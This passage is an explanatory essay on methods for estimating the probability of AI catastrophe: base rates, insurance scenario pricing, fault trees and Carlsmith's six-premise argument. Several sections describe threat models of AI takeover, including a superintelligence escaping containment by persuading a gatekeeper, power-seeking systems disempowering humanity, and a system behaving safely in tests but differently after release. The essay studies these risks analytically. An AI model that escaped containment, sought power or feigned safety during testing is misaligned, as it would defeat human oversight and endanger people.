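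$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

For the shuttle after its 22 safe flights, this gives 1/24, or about 4%, which is higher than the 1.5% from the full record, even though the full record includes both disasters. With so few flights, the starting assumption still strongly affects the estimate, and under that assumption a 90% chance of disaster is as likely as a 1% chance.

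Applying the formula to an AI catastrophe requires choosing when the trials began. If they began in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, there have been seventy years without a catastrophe, and the probability for next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. If only the last ten years count, because earlier programs could hardly have hurt anyone, the probability is 1/12, or about 8%. The second estimate is six times the first solely because of the choice of $n$, since both assume the same past events. For superintelligence itself, $n$ is zero because nobody has built one, and the formula gives 1/2, which reflects only its starting assumption and no evidence.

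Over longer periods, the results become hard to take seriously. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least one event in the next $m$ years is $m/(n+m+1)$. Over 75 years, that is 51% after 70 years without an event and 87% after 10. We would get the same percentages for any disaster that hasn't happened in that time, including impossible ones.

For threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff used a different starting assumption, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1 and makes the estimate after $n$ clean trials $0.5/(n+1)$. That is 4.5% after ten years and 0.7% after seventy, roughly half of Laplace's figures. His range for inventions, 0.61% to 6.33%, corresponds to about eighty harmless cases at the low end and about seven at the high end. He counted both single inventions and whole categories of them, and people can reasonably disagree about either count.

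### Why extinction is never in the record

Estimating the risk of human extinction from past events has a further problem, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction. If civilizations on 1,000 planets each had a 1% chance of dying out each year, and those on another 1,000 had a 0.01% chance, about 495 would survive seventy years in the first group and 993 in the second. Historians on all the surviving planets would find seventy years without an extinction, so they couldn't use that record to tell which group their planet was in.

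She might still learn something from being alive. The safe group has about twice as many survivors, so if she thinks of herself as a random survivor from all 2,000 planets, she should favor the safe group by two to one. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is legitimate. Without it, the clean record provides no information, so Laplace's rule can't be applied to extinction. Someone who accepts the reasoning can apply the rule but still has to choose $n$.

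This selection effect is a much smaller problem for catastrophes that leave most people alive. If AI had caused a pandemic that killed 50 million people, we would know, so the absence of one is evidence about the risk. Near misses and the extinction of other species also leave witnesses, which is one reason to use the species class despite its faults. Freitas-Groff noted that the effect might make natural threats like asteroids look safer relative to man-made ones.

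### Stories for underwriters

Counting also misses any kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) proposed filling this gap with invented disasters priced by insurance underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and what to charge. They borrowed the idea from the American government's terrorism insurance program, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but the program specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind, so insurers could look up which of their customers would be downwind.

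For AI, the procedure runs in rounds:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurer, has writers produce a detailed story of a catastrophe. One of the paper's examples is a terrorist who uses AI to make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 subway passengers.
2. Underwriters estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile they watch for real incidents and revise their estimates of those.
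4. The agency combines the imagined and the observed events into summary figures for decision-makers.
5. It publishes the story and the figures, and then starts again with a new story.

Each round moves one event from the unimagined to the imagined, but some events always remain unimagined. The paper uses a Latin phrase for these, meaning that only God knows them. They correspond to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, and the procedure doesn't estimate them.

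To combine the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues model losses as a Lévy process. We can picture it as the balance of an account over time. The balance drifts steadily, wobbles a little from day to day, and occasionally drops sharply:

$$X_t = \alpha t + \sigma w(t) - \sum_{n=1}^{N_t} Z_n$$

The first term is the drift and the second is the wobble. The last term adds up the drops, where $N_t$ is the number of catastrophes so far and $Z_n$ is the loss from each. The speculators deliberately ignore the drift and wobble and estimate only the drops. If catastrophes of one kind occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per year and cause an average loss of $\xi$, the expected loss is $\lambda\xi$ per year. A sum of Lévy processes is another Lévy process, so the agency can add up different kinds of catastrophe, as long as no event is counted twice.

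Suppose the underwriters give one scenario a rate of 1 in 100 per year and a loss of $50 billion, which adds $500 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically, and has only a 20% chance of thinking of the scenario, will underestimate the total by $400 million a year on average. Carpenter and colleagues prove a general version of this, but they measure the error against the speculators' own estimate. The proof therefore shows that leaving out scenarios lowers the total, but nobody knows whether the higher total is closer to the truth.

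Carpenter and colleagues keep writers and underwriters independent because a vivid story can frighten its writer into overestimating its probability. The underwriters can read the story skeptically and give it a rate close to zero. This works only if they stay calm. Carpenter and colleagues assume in their model that the underwriters' error shrinks as the story becomes more extreme, and they concede that an anxious group could trigger a false alarm. The underwriters also never find out how wrong they were about an event that doesn't happen.

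Another assumption is that catastrophes are independent, so one attack does not make the next more likely. Carpenter and colleagues admit that real attacks often cluster, for instance after someone discovers a new technique. They also admit that a misaligned AI might prefer actions nobody has imagined, and they suggest keeping some of the stories secret from it.

### How the largest losses drive the result

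The model also assumes that the average loss $\xi$ is finite. For some kinds of damage this may be false. Many losses roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an incident costs more than $x$ is

$$P(Z > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{a}$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that counts. The exponent $a$ sets how quickly large losses become rare.

Suppose two AI incidents a year each cost at least $10 million. A loss of $100 billion is 10,000 times that minimum. With an exponent of 1, losses at least that large occur at a rate of $2 \times 10{,}000^{-1} = 0.0002$ per year, or once in 5,000 years. With an exponent of 0.7, the rate is $2 \times 10{,}000^{-0.7} \approx 0.003$, or about once in 315 years. The second rate is about sixteen times the first, but it would be hard to tell which exponent is right from a few years of ordinary incidents.

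At an exponent of 1 or below, the average loss is infinite. At 0.7, losses ten times as large are only about five times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds about twice as much to the average as the one before. Real losses can't exceed what the world contains, but the estimate then depends on where the analyst sets the ceiling. In the example with an exponent of 0.7, the expected loss is about $1 billion a year if no incident can cost more than $100 billion, and about $4.2 billion if the ceiling is $10 trillion.

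Exponents this low do appear in data on computer crime. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data and found an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of identities lost in each large event. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, covering more than 150 events that each hit several organizations, and found an exponent of about 0.74 for the number of victims per event. Both exponents describe numbers of victims, and the financial cost of an event doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to that number.

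Henderson and colleagues then extrapolated that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data would happen about once in 206 years and cost up to $200 billion. They find this reassuring because several natural disasters in the last twenty years cost more than $100 billion and insurance markets survived. The 206 years is an average over many resampled versions of the data, though, with a standard deviation of 621 years. The data also fit a lognormal distribution, in which huge events are much rarer, at least as well. Henderson and colleagues also assume that future attacks will come from the same process as past ones, which people who worry about AI attackers doubt.

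### What insurers did about AI

Insurers must either price such risks or refuse to cover them. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some liability policies. They included AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, according to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims from "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it did not yet plan to use its exclusion.

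In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for most American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims. The law firm Jones Day explained in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) that the exclusions are optional and that many AI losses still fell under ordinary policies as of April. Accounts differ on how many insurers use the exclusions. Artzt and deVadoss write in *Agentic AI and the law* that most large insurers have adopted this wording or something broader. But a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) said in July that insurers were still deciding. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were spreading through professional liability policies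 as well.

Several cyber insurers, by contrast, now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, though often only up to a low limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). A $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. A few companies, including Munich Re, sell separate cover for AI that performs badly or produces made-up information. Reuters found that insurers struggle to price cover for autonomous agents because they have so few past claims to work from.

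Besides the shortage of claims, insurers face the problem that AI losses may not be independent, and insurance works by pooling independent losses. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim this year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 of them, give or take 10, and safely set aside a little more than $100 million. Now suppose all the customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1% chance of a fault that hits everyone. The expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing this year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

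The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, estimated in July 2026 that a catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. It also estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in ordinary policies that don't mention AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Some people in the industry dismissed the warning as part of a sales campaign.

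An insurer may exclude a very improbable loss if it would hit many policyholders at once, so the exclusions are not forecasts of catastrophe. Artzt and deVadoss compare AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, when no insurer would accept unlimited liability for an accident and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurance prices also don't reflect the worst outcomes, because a policy pays only up to its limit and no one would be left to file a claim after human extinction.

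### Historical analogies

Some past events are worth studying even though we can't calculate a rate from them. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and fewer than 200 men captured the Inca emperor, and the Spanish went on to conquer an empire of millions. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and came to govern much of India. People who worry about superintelligence often cite such cases to argue that a small but more capable party can take control of a much larger society.

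This is reasonable as qualitative evidence. Pizarro is a counterexample to the claim that a newcomer with few resources could never take over. The cases also suggest how a takeover might work. Pizarro exploited a civil war and seized the one man whose orders everyone followed, while the Company gradually took over tax collection and raised its own army. Someone looking for warning signs in AI could ask which institutions already depend on AI that heavily.

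But people choose these examples because the takeover succeeded, so the lists omit failures such as Italy's defeat by Ethiopia at Adwa in 1896. The success rate depends on the number of attempts, since twenty successful conquests would be 80% of 25 attempts but 1% of 2,000. Some conquests also succeeded for reasons that may not apply to AI, such as the smallpox that had already devastated the Incas. Another difference makes AI look more dangerous. Pizarro was no more intelligent than the people he conquered, but a superintelligence would be more intelligent than humans.

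A list of conquests is therefore more useful to the writers in *Dark Speculation* than to anyone calculating a rate, because the writers need only a plausible chain of events and can leave the underwriters to judge how often it would succeed.

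## Breaking a catastrophe into steps and multiplying probabilities

Engineers prefer to estimate the probability of each step in a disaster separately and then combine the results, whereas an underwriter who reads a disaster scenario has to judge the whole sequence at once. The engineers' method can work even for a disaster that has never happened, as long as there is evidence about the individual steps. In the early 1970s, for example, nobody had a useful record of large reactor meltdowns, but power companies knew how often pumps and valves failed.

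### Fault trees and event trees

According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from its parts was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, directed it with Saul Levine, a government official. A reactor has thousands of safety components. Wellock writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen wanted to use newer computers and growing operating records to add up the probabilities of countless chains of failures.

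The study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree works forward from a starting event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree, the kind of diagram that Critch and Russell adapted for their classification, works back from an unwanted event, such as the failure of the emergency cooling. In its reactor analyses, the power company EDF Energy uses fault trees to find the probability that each safety system fails, then uses those probabilities in event trees to calculate how often each starting event would damage the core.

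Logic gates connect the causes in a fault tree. With an AND gate, the event happens only if all the causes below it happen. If two causes are independent and have probabilities $p$ and $q$, we multiply them:

$$P(\text{both}) = pq$$

With an OR gate, one cause is enough. The chance of avoiding both is $(1-p)(1-q)$, so

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)(1-q)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. Two emergency pumps each fail 1% of the time, and either one could cool the reactor alone, so pump failures stop emergency cooling only if both pumps fail. The probability of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But both pumps need the same power supply, which fails 0.1% of the time. The probability that the power fails or both pumps do is $1 - (0.999 \times 0.9999)$, or about 0.11%. Multiplying this by the rate of pipe breaks gives core damage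 about once in 900,000 years. If the containment building then leaks in one case out of ten, radioactivity escapes about once in nine million years.

Leaving out the power supply would have made the estimated risk eleven times too low. Engineers look for such weak points by listing the "minimal cut sets", which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines as the smallest combinations of component failures that bring down the whole system. The minimal cut sets here are the power supply alone and the two pumps together. Failures of several safeguards from a single cause, called "common mode failures", usually matter more than separate failures that happen to coincide. The NRC published an appendix to the study on common mode failures.

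Rasmussen's team had little data for many of its inputs, but according to the NRC's own history of the project, the executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with a confidence that hid how uncertain they were. Strong criticism of the calculations led the commission to set up an outside review in 1977, and in 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Reactor engineers still use the method, and analysts have since adapted it to AI, for example to model misuse in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

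### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for one kind of disaster. In this scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. It then produces a series of ever more intelligent successors, a process called takeoff, until one has enough of an advantage to dominate the world and uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe.

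The tree splits into two halves, and both must come true. A superintelligence has to gain the advantage, and it has to act unsafely. Each half requires three conditions, so there are six in all, and removing any one of them prevents the catastrophe:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. Someone creates a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
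5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum broke down the second, third and fourth conditions further. A seed AI could have a new design, copy a whole human brain, or be of some other kind. Their new designs are human-level general AI, a program that is good at little except AI research, a partial imitation of the brain, and "other". Any one of these would be enough. Copying a brain requires all three of these steps to succeed: scanning the brain in detail, translating the scan into a digital model, and running the model.

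Containment has two layers. The first limits takeoff and is meant to stop the AI from becoming superintelligent, and the second is a set of barriers meant to hold the AI if it does. Takeoff could be too fast for anyone to intervene or slow enough that people could act, and in either case it could come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. The second layer fails if the developers never build it or if the AI escapes, for example by persuading a human gatekeeper to let it out.

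The text first joins these two layers with "or", but then restates this as the AI having to take off *and* escape containment. If each layer independently has a 50% chance of failing, an OR gate gives a 75% overall chance of failure, while an AND gate gives 25%. AND fits the definition of containment better, because the AI gains its advantage only if it gets past both layers.

Barrett and Baum sort approaches to goal safety into three classes. Some researchers want mathematical proofs before anyone starts the AI, others want to train it towards safe goals while it grows, and the third class covers all other approaches. Each approach can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the programmers make a mistake, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff, which makes $3 \times 5 \times 2 = 30$ entries at the bottom of the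 tree.

Barrett and Baum also tried sorting the safety measures by type, but they didn't know whether to connect them with an AND gate or an OR gate, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". Four measures can go into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during takeoff, and "other". Any one of them might be enough, in which case all four have to fail before the AI is unsafe (an AND gate). Or the AI might need all four, because safe goals are useless if they change later, in which case a single failure makes it unsafe (an OR gate). Estimating each measure's failure probability more carefully would not make up for choosing the wrong gate. If each measure fails 30% of the time, independently, the probability that the AI is unsafe is $0.3^4$, or 0.8%, with an AND gate and $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, with an OR gate.

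The tree contains no probabilities. Barrett and Baum thought that estimating them rigorously would require much more research, and offered the tree as a guide to what could be done in the meantime. They attached possible interventions to the branches each would affect. Review boards, for instance, could stop the riskiest seed AI projects or require containment. Enhancing human abilities would help mainly in a slow takeoff, since even enhanced people couldn't keep up with a fast one.

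### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to put numbers on such a chain is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written by a philosopher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It considers systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. These systems needn't be superintelligent, and Carlsmith didn't assume that a single system takes over or that progress is sudden.

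His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so he could multiply the probabilities without assuming independence.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
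| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the first premise is his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy and expert opinion. For the second, he thought planning and strategic awareness would be useful for many jobs, but he gave a 20% chance that collections of specialized programs would do the work instead.

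He was more doubtful about the third premise. Machine learning selects systems for how they behave, without giving developers direct control over their goals, so he expected perfectly safe systems to be very hard to build. But a system has to behave safely only in the situations it meets. He also expected tests to expose many problems before release, unless the system successfully pretended to be safe. He thought companies would also have reasons not to release a system they distrusted.

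Carlsmith gave the fourth premise a higher probability because it assumes the third. He expected that if unsafe systems are easier to build and still tempting, less careful developers would use them and competition would push others to follow. But smaller accidents would probably serve as warnings. On the fifth premise, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina and falls far short of humans losing control. People might contain the problem and then change laws and practices, as they did after nuclear accidents. He admitted that he had thought little about the sixth premise. It could be false if the AI systems went on to create a good future, and Barrett and Baum assumed in their model that losing control isn't in itself a catastrophe.

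The result is about 5%, which Carlsmith called unstable and subjective. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Six equal probabilities multiply to 1% if each is 46% and to 40% if each is 86%, so two people can reach totals that far apart by differing by 40 percentage points on each premise, as reasonable people do on many questions.

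In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh, for example from 65% to 74%, is enough to double the overall estimate.

Both figures record what one person believed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and his first premise in particular depended on forecasts of AI progress from that time. A reader who now thinks the first two premises are certain can divide them out, which leaves 5.1%/0.52, or about 10%. But she should also reconsider the other premises, because his 40% for the third partly reflected how much safety research people could do in fifty years, and researchers will have had less time if the systems arrive early.

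### Models in software

A chain of six probabilities can't easily show that one fact affects several steps. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a 2022 report by Clarke, Cottier and colleagues on the MTAIR project, addressed this with a network of linked hypotheses in Analytica, a program for decision models. In such a network, the speed of AI progress can influence both whether researchers solve alignment in time and whether people can correct a mistake later. The report mostly mapped the connections and left the probabilities for later work.

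Martin, Chrisman and Englander followed it in 2023 with *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which rebuilt Carlsmith's argument in the same software. Users could replace his probabilities with their own or with those of people who had reviewed his report, enter a range instead of a single number, and see which inputs affected the total most. This makes it easier to see where two people disagree. If one says 2% and the other 40%, they may differ on only one or two premises and can argue about those, although the software doesn't test whether the premises are the right ones.

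### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2% chance. Six stages at even odds multiply to 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. The AI safety researcher Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used the forecast as an example of a mistake he thought was common, in which a forecaster lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number.

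A single outcome doesn't prove that a 2% forecast was wrong, since one in fifty such events should happen. But Yudkowsky also had an explanation for the mistake. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his main point, that each stage needs a conditional probability. Someone estimating a late stage should imagine a world where Trump has already won the earlier ones, and in that world he is clearly a stronger candidate than he seemed in August 2015. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead kept picturing Trump as he seemed in August.

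People also hesitate to give any stage a very high probability, which can make the product too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of prediction markets in late March 2016, which put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at about 75%. That implies something like 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for then getting through the convention. A cautious forecaster might have thought 90% overconfident. The underestimate gets worse as stages are added. If the true conditional probability of every stage is 95% but the forecaster never goes above 80%, six stages give 26% instead of 74%, and ten give 11% instead of 60%.

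A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, a reader objected that Carlsmith had calculated the probability of one set of scenarios and then treated it as the probability of catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI in general.

Carlsmith discussed all three problems. He agreed that his premises give only a lower bound, because systems could seek power without meeting his definition, or people could build them out of curiosity without strong incentives. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. He also deliberately excluded some dangers, such as AI that helps people seize power, so his figure was not meant as the total risk from AI.

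To check whether the number of premises had biased his estimate, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence, as he acknowledged, because he was used to the longer version and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. A better test would be to give each version to a different group of people who had seen neither.

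His strongest reply was that a short argument can hide the same steps. Someone who directly estimates the chance of an AI takeover may forget how many things have to happen first, and some events really do require many. The multiplication itself is always valid with conditional probabilities:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ means the probability of $B$ if $A$ is true. The fallacy is therefore a criticism of the numbers people put into the formula. Nobody has shown how large the resulting bias is in Carlsmith's case. His reasons for the fourth premise suggest that he did update on the third, at least to some extent.

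Lists of alternatives cause the opposite bias. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that moderate-looking probabilities can also push an estimate up when any one of many events would be enough to cause the outcome. In Barrett and Baum's tree, each approach to goal safety fails if any of ten things goes wrong. An analyst who gives each of them 10% gets a failure probability of $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. If she had divided the same worries into five entries at 10% each, she would have got 41%.

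The choice between a chain and a list often depends on what the analyst treats as the normal outcome. Carlsmith asked what has to go wrong for humanity to lose control, but we could also ask what has to go right. If survival required five successes at 80% each, the chance of survival would be only 33%. Both descriptions can be correct, and they give the same answer if the probabilities are consistent. If someone gets a 5% risk from one and a 67% risk from the other, her assumptions are inconsistent, and she should find the one responsible before quoting either number.

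### When the inputs are uncertain

So far each step has had a single probability, but people are usually unsure what that probability is. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. If the two probabilities are independent, there are four equally likely cases, with products of 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. The mean of these products is 0.25 and the median is 0.09.

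Bates argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that this difference matters a great deal for AI. He ran Carlsmith's model many times with inputs drawn from survey answers, and got a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control. He thought it more likely than not that the risk is below 3%, and wrote that "means are misleading" when the inputs are this uncertain. A few cases in which every step is likely can raise the mean far above the typical case.

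A decision about whether to prevent a catastrophe should use the mean probability, even though the typical case can be much safer. Suppose the catastrophe in the two-step example would cost $100 billion and a government could rule it out for $15 billion. The median probability gives an expected loss of $9 billion, so a government relying on it would do nothing. But the government doesn't know which of the four cases it is in. The expected loss is $81 billion in one of them and averages $25 billion across all four, so paying the $15 billion is clearly better. The median is a poor basis for this decision because it would be the same if the worst case had a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.81.

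Bates's figure of 1.6% is based on a geometric mean of odds rather than a mean of probabilities. This method multiplies the odds from $n$ cases and takes the $n$th root. In the two-step example it gives about 13%, half the ordinary mean. A commenter in the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* asked whether averaging over possible worlds in this way is meaningful. Another thought the geometric mean was a good default for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people, with some exceptions.

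Combining forecasts is a different task from averaging over possible worlds. Two forecasters who say 1% and 50% may each have evidence the other lacks, and how best to combine their views is an open question. But once we have decided that the worlds in the example are equally likely, the laws of probability require the ordinary mean. Anyone who uses the 1.6% in a decision therefore has to treat the spread as disagreement between forecasters, not as a set of chances of living in a safe or a dangerous world.

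The spread is still useful for deciding whether to do research first. In the example, a study that revealed the true case would let the government pay the $15 billion only when the risk is 0.81. The government's average cost would fall to $8.5 billion, so the study would be worth up to $6.5 billion. Bates drew a similar conclusion and recommended that funders spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world.

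Correlation between the inputs changes the mean. If both steps in the example always have the same probability, the product is either 0.01 or 0.81, and the mean rises from 0.25 to 0.41. The inputs are likely to be correlated for AI, because if a system's goals are very hard to control, unsafe systems are more likely to be deployed and people are more likely to fail when they try to correct them. Carlsmith noticed the problem when he drew probabilities for his premises at random from ranges. The results varied less than when he set them all low or all high, but the method missed some of the correlations. A simulation that draws each input independently will tend to understate the mean when the real inputs rise and fall together.

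### When the model is wrong

Varying the inputs doesn't test the structure of the model. A missing branch or a wrong gate stays wrong however many times the computer runs it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that a risk calculation never gives the probability of a catastrophe, only the probability if the argument behind the calculation is sound. With $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

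$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility of a flaw contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, to the total risk. That is nearly all of the total, which is about a hundred times the calculated figure.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. In 1954, American scientists who understood the theory well and had every reason to be careful expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It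 yielded 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving one kind of lithium.

Their main example was the fear that particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. An influential analysis had used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from one danger at an American accelerator below two in a billion per year. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance that the argument was flawed would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied on the Earth's survival so far without accounting for the selection effect that keeps extinction out of the historical record. Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark corrected it after the accelerator had been running for five years, and their estimate of the risk was even lower.

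Ord and colleagues agree that an unknown error can generally make the true risk either smaller or larger than calculated, but if the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. For AI, the correction therefore depends on the estimate being corrected. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Carlsmith's model is seriously flawed, and that the risk would then be anywhere from zero to 50%. His 5% estimate becomes 4% to 14%. The possibility of model error makes his estimate less reliable, but doesn't show that it is too low.

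The calculation can include some model errors. Barrett and Baum suggested giving each version of their "AND/OR?" gates a probability. With even odds, the two results for the seed AI's safety measures, 0.8% and 76%, average to about 38%. This only works for alternatives that someone has thought of. Nobody can estimate well how likely a catastrophe is if a model fails for an unknown reason, and the total risk depends heavily on that number. In the one-in-a-million example, changing that estimate from 1% to 10% raises the total from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand.

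A very low risk estimate for a superintelligence therefore needs more than a careful calculation. Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, so that all of them would have to fail at once. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. For AI, the flaws may well be related. Two safety arguments for the same system could both rely on its behaviour in tests, and both would fail if it behaved differently after release.

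## Asking experts, forecasters and AI models for probabilities

Carlsmith's 5% was one person's belief, and many others have announced their own figure, which people in the industry call a "p(doom)". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* But Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low.

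Hinton said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". It also isn't clear what the numbers refer to. Scribner describes Amodei's figure as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes his 25% as the chance of human extinction.

Expert elicitation collects such beliefs more carefully. Organizers ask many people the same precisely worded question and record their reasons as well as their estimates. They often let participants revise their answers after reading what others wrote.

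### A tournament and a debate

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. For several months, specialists and "superforecasters" estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitical questions whose answers became known fairly soon.

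The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a wider spread than the gap between the two medians.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The idea is that careful people will get closer to the truth, so the best way to predict their forecasts is to be careful too. This fails if there is too little evidence for care to help, or if there is an easier way to guess what others will say, such as looking up the results of the last tournament.

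*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though the organizers paid for persuading others. Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological and nuclear disasters, so part of the disagreement may have been about how fragile the world is in general. Those who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities for every kind of catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the lower figures are right, because someone can accurately predict what a group believes even when the group is wrong.

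Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues then ran a smaller, more intensive study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, made up of domain experts, started with a median probability of about 25% and ended at 20%. The skeptical group, mainly superforecasters, started at about 0.1% and ended at 0.12%.

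The two groups also looked for "cruxes", meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. A forecaster's current probability has to equal the average of what she would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Suppose she is at 20%, would rise to 35% if a test found a certain dangerous capability, and thinks that result 25% likely. To be consistent, she must fall to 15% if the test finds nothing:

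$$0.25 \times 35\% + 0.75 \times 15\% = 20\%$$

A good crux has to be able to move a forecaster's probability in either direction. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the best crux the groups found would have closed only about 5% of the gap between them in expectation, or about one percentage point out of twenty. Most of the disagreement concerned things that nobody expected to observe by 2030.

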